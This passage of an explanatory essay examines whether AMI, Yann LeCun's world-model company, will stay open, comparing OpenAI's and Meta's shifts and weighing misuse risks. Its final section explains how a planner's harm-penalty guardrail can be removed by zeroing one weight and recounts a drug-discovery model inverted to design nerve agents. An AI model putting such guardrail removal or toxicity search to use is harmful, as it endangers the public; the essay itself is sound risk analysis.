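### How OpenAI and Meta changed course

OpenAI made a stronger promise than AMI has. When it launched as a non-profit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. But its certificate of incorporation committed it only to seek to open its technology "when applicable".

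Money was probably the main reason for the change. OpenAI concluded that it needed far more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 it created a company in which investors could earn a limited profit, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. The next year it offered GPT-3 through a paid service instead of publishing the weights. OpenAI also had safety concerns, which it had raised when it released GPT-2 in stages. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training method and data, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI published open weights again with gpt-oss in 2025, but kept its strongest models closed.

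Meta never made a founding promise of openness, and its decision to open Llama 2 was a business one. According to French Tech Journal, LeCun said at VivaTech that Meta's leaders debated the release every week, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief, argued vehemently for it. Mark Zuckerberg eventually agreed and asked them how to do it. The 2023 release gave start-ups a free base model to build on.

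In 2024, Zuckerberg publicly argued, as LeCun did, that Meta didn't depend on selling access to models. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Meta was spending enormous sums to catch up with its rivals, and a model that expensive is harder to give away. Meta kept some later models closed before returning to open release in the summer of 2026.

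LeCun's own research at Meta suffered in the same period. Zuckerberg and Bosworth had supported his work on world models, but in 2025 Zuckerberg set up TBD Lab to connect the research division with the Llama team, and the researchers ended up working on its short-term goals. Talk of restricting publications followed. This is only LeCun's side, though he insists he isn't bitter. RoboJEPA shows that Meta's researchers can still publish a great deal.

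AMI's position is closer to OpenAI's in 2019 than to Meta's in 2023. Meta could give Llama away because advertising paid for it. AMI has no other business, so a working world model will be the main thing it has to sell.

### Whether anything binds AMI

Nothing AMI has published legally commits it to openness. It is a private company whose investors expect a return, and it could stop publishing at any time.

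The investors may want different things. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when models spread. Toyota Ventures, Samsung and the Dassault family's industrial group have links to manufacturers that might prefer to get AMI's technology before their competitors do. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and saw it given away, is also an investor, though probably with a much smaller stake.

AMI has practical reasons to publish. Many researchers it wants to hire care about publishing, and some of its staff also work at universities that expect them to publish. LeCun's reputation is also at stake, and he has already left one employer partly over this issue. But he is AMI's chairman, not its chief executive, and these incentives will weaken if the company finds something valuable enough to keep secret.

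AMI could make a firmer commitment under French law, which since 2019 has let a company write a social purpose into its statutes and become a *société à mission*. A committee monitors the company's progress, and an independent body checks it. AMI could adopt openness as its purpose, though OpenAI's certificate shows how much the wording would matter. A rule such as "publish the weights of every model described in a paper within twelve months" would be easy to check, whereas a promise to support open science would leave almost every decision to the managers.

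### What AMI's openness does for assistants

AMI's openness does little to support LeCun's argument about assistants, even if the company keeps every promise. AMI lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as its main markets. A planner that guides a robot arm doesn't generate opinions about elections, and opening it wouldn't give anyone in Senegal or India a chatbot in their own language. LeCun pursues open assistants through the AI Alliance and Project Tapestry instead.

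Wearable devices are the exception. LeCun expects people to use assistants through smart glasses, which might need a world model to interpret sights and sounds. Pascale Fung, AMI's research and innovation chief, has described wearable assistants that could help someone find their way through the Paris metro or make pastry. If AMI's technology ended up in those glasses, the company would help decide what an assistant detects and suggests. Its openness would then matter for the same reasons that a language model's does.

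LeCun's view of the future makes AMI's policy more important than its current products suggest. At a conference in Paris in July, he said that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). If he is right and AMI succeeds, the most capable machines would run on a kind of model that only AMI and a few other organisations could build. Everything he says about a handful of companies in California and China would then apply to his own company, and governments and manufacturers would want its weights on their own machines in case their access was cut off.

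If Yann LeCun is wrong about language models, AMI may still build good robot software, but its openness will have little effect on who controls information.

### Misuse of open world models

LeCun's main defence of open language models, that they mostly repeat what is already in books, doesn't apply to world models. He values world models because they can do more. He told Manyika that people use their mental models to plan "in a new situation that you've never faced before", and he wants machines to do the same. A machine that can plan this way can also find new ways to reach harmful goals.

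Its safeguards may also be easier to remove. AMI says its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails". One simple way to build such a guardrail is to add a penalty to the planner's formula:

minimise ‖*ẑ*ₕ − *g*‖² + *κ* × *predicted harm*

Here *κ* sets how strongly the planner avoids harm. Anyone who has the code can set *κ* to zero, without the retraining needed to remove a language model's refusals. A developer could instead build the limits into the robot's motors or control hardware, where changing the planner wouldn't affect them.

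The added risk from today's models is very small. H-JEPA moves simulated robots through mazes and simulated arms around a table, and RoboJEPA's real-world tasks are grasping, lifting and placing objects. Someone who wants to build an armed drone already has better software. Physical attacks also spread more slowly than cyberattacks, because a criminal can copy a program for free but has to buy every drone.

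Science may be the more worrying use. LeCun hopes that world models will help design materials and chemical compounds by searching for whatever produces a desired property. The same search works for harmful properties. In 2022, scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of the molecules, and making and using such a chemical is much harder than designing it. But a general model that could also plan the laboratory work would remove part of that difficulty.

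An attacker could use a model of a particular factory to search for the sequence of commands that does the most damage. The factory's owner would want the model's weights kept private for commercial reasons anyway. AMI could still publish the method and a general model trained on public data, which would give other researchers most of what they need.

World models may give developers more warning of new skills than language models do. Zholus and colleagues found that as training computation grows, prediction error falls smoothly and success at robot tasks improves. If this holds for larger models, AMI could estimate roughly when a model would gain a worrying physical skill, and test for it before deciding what to release.
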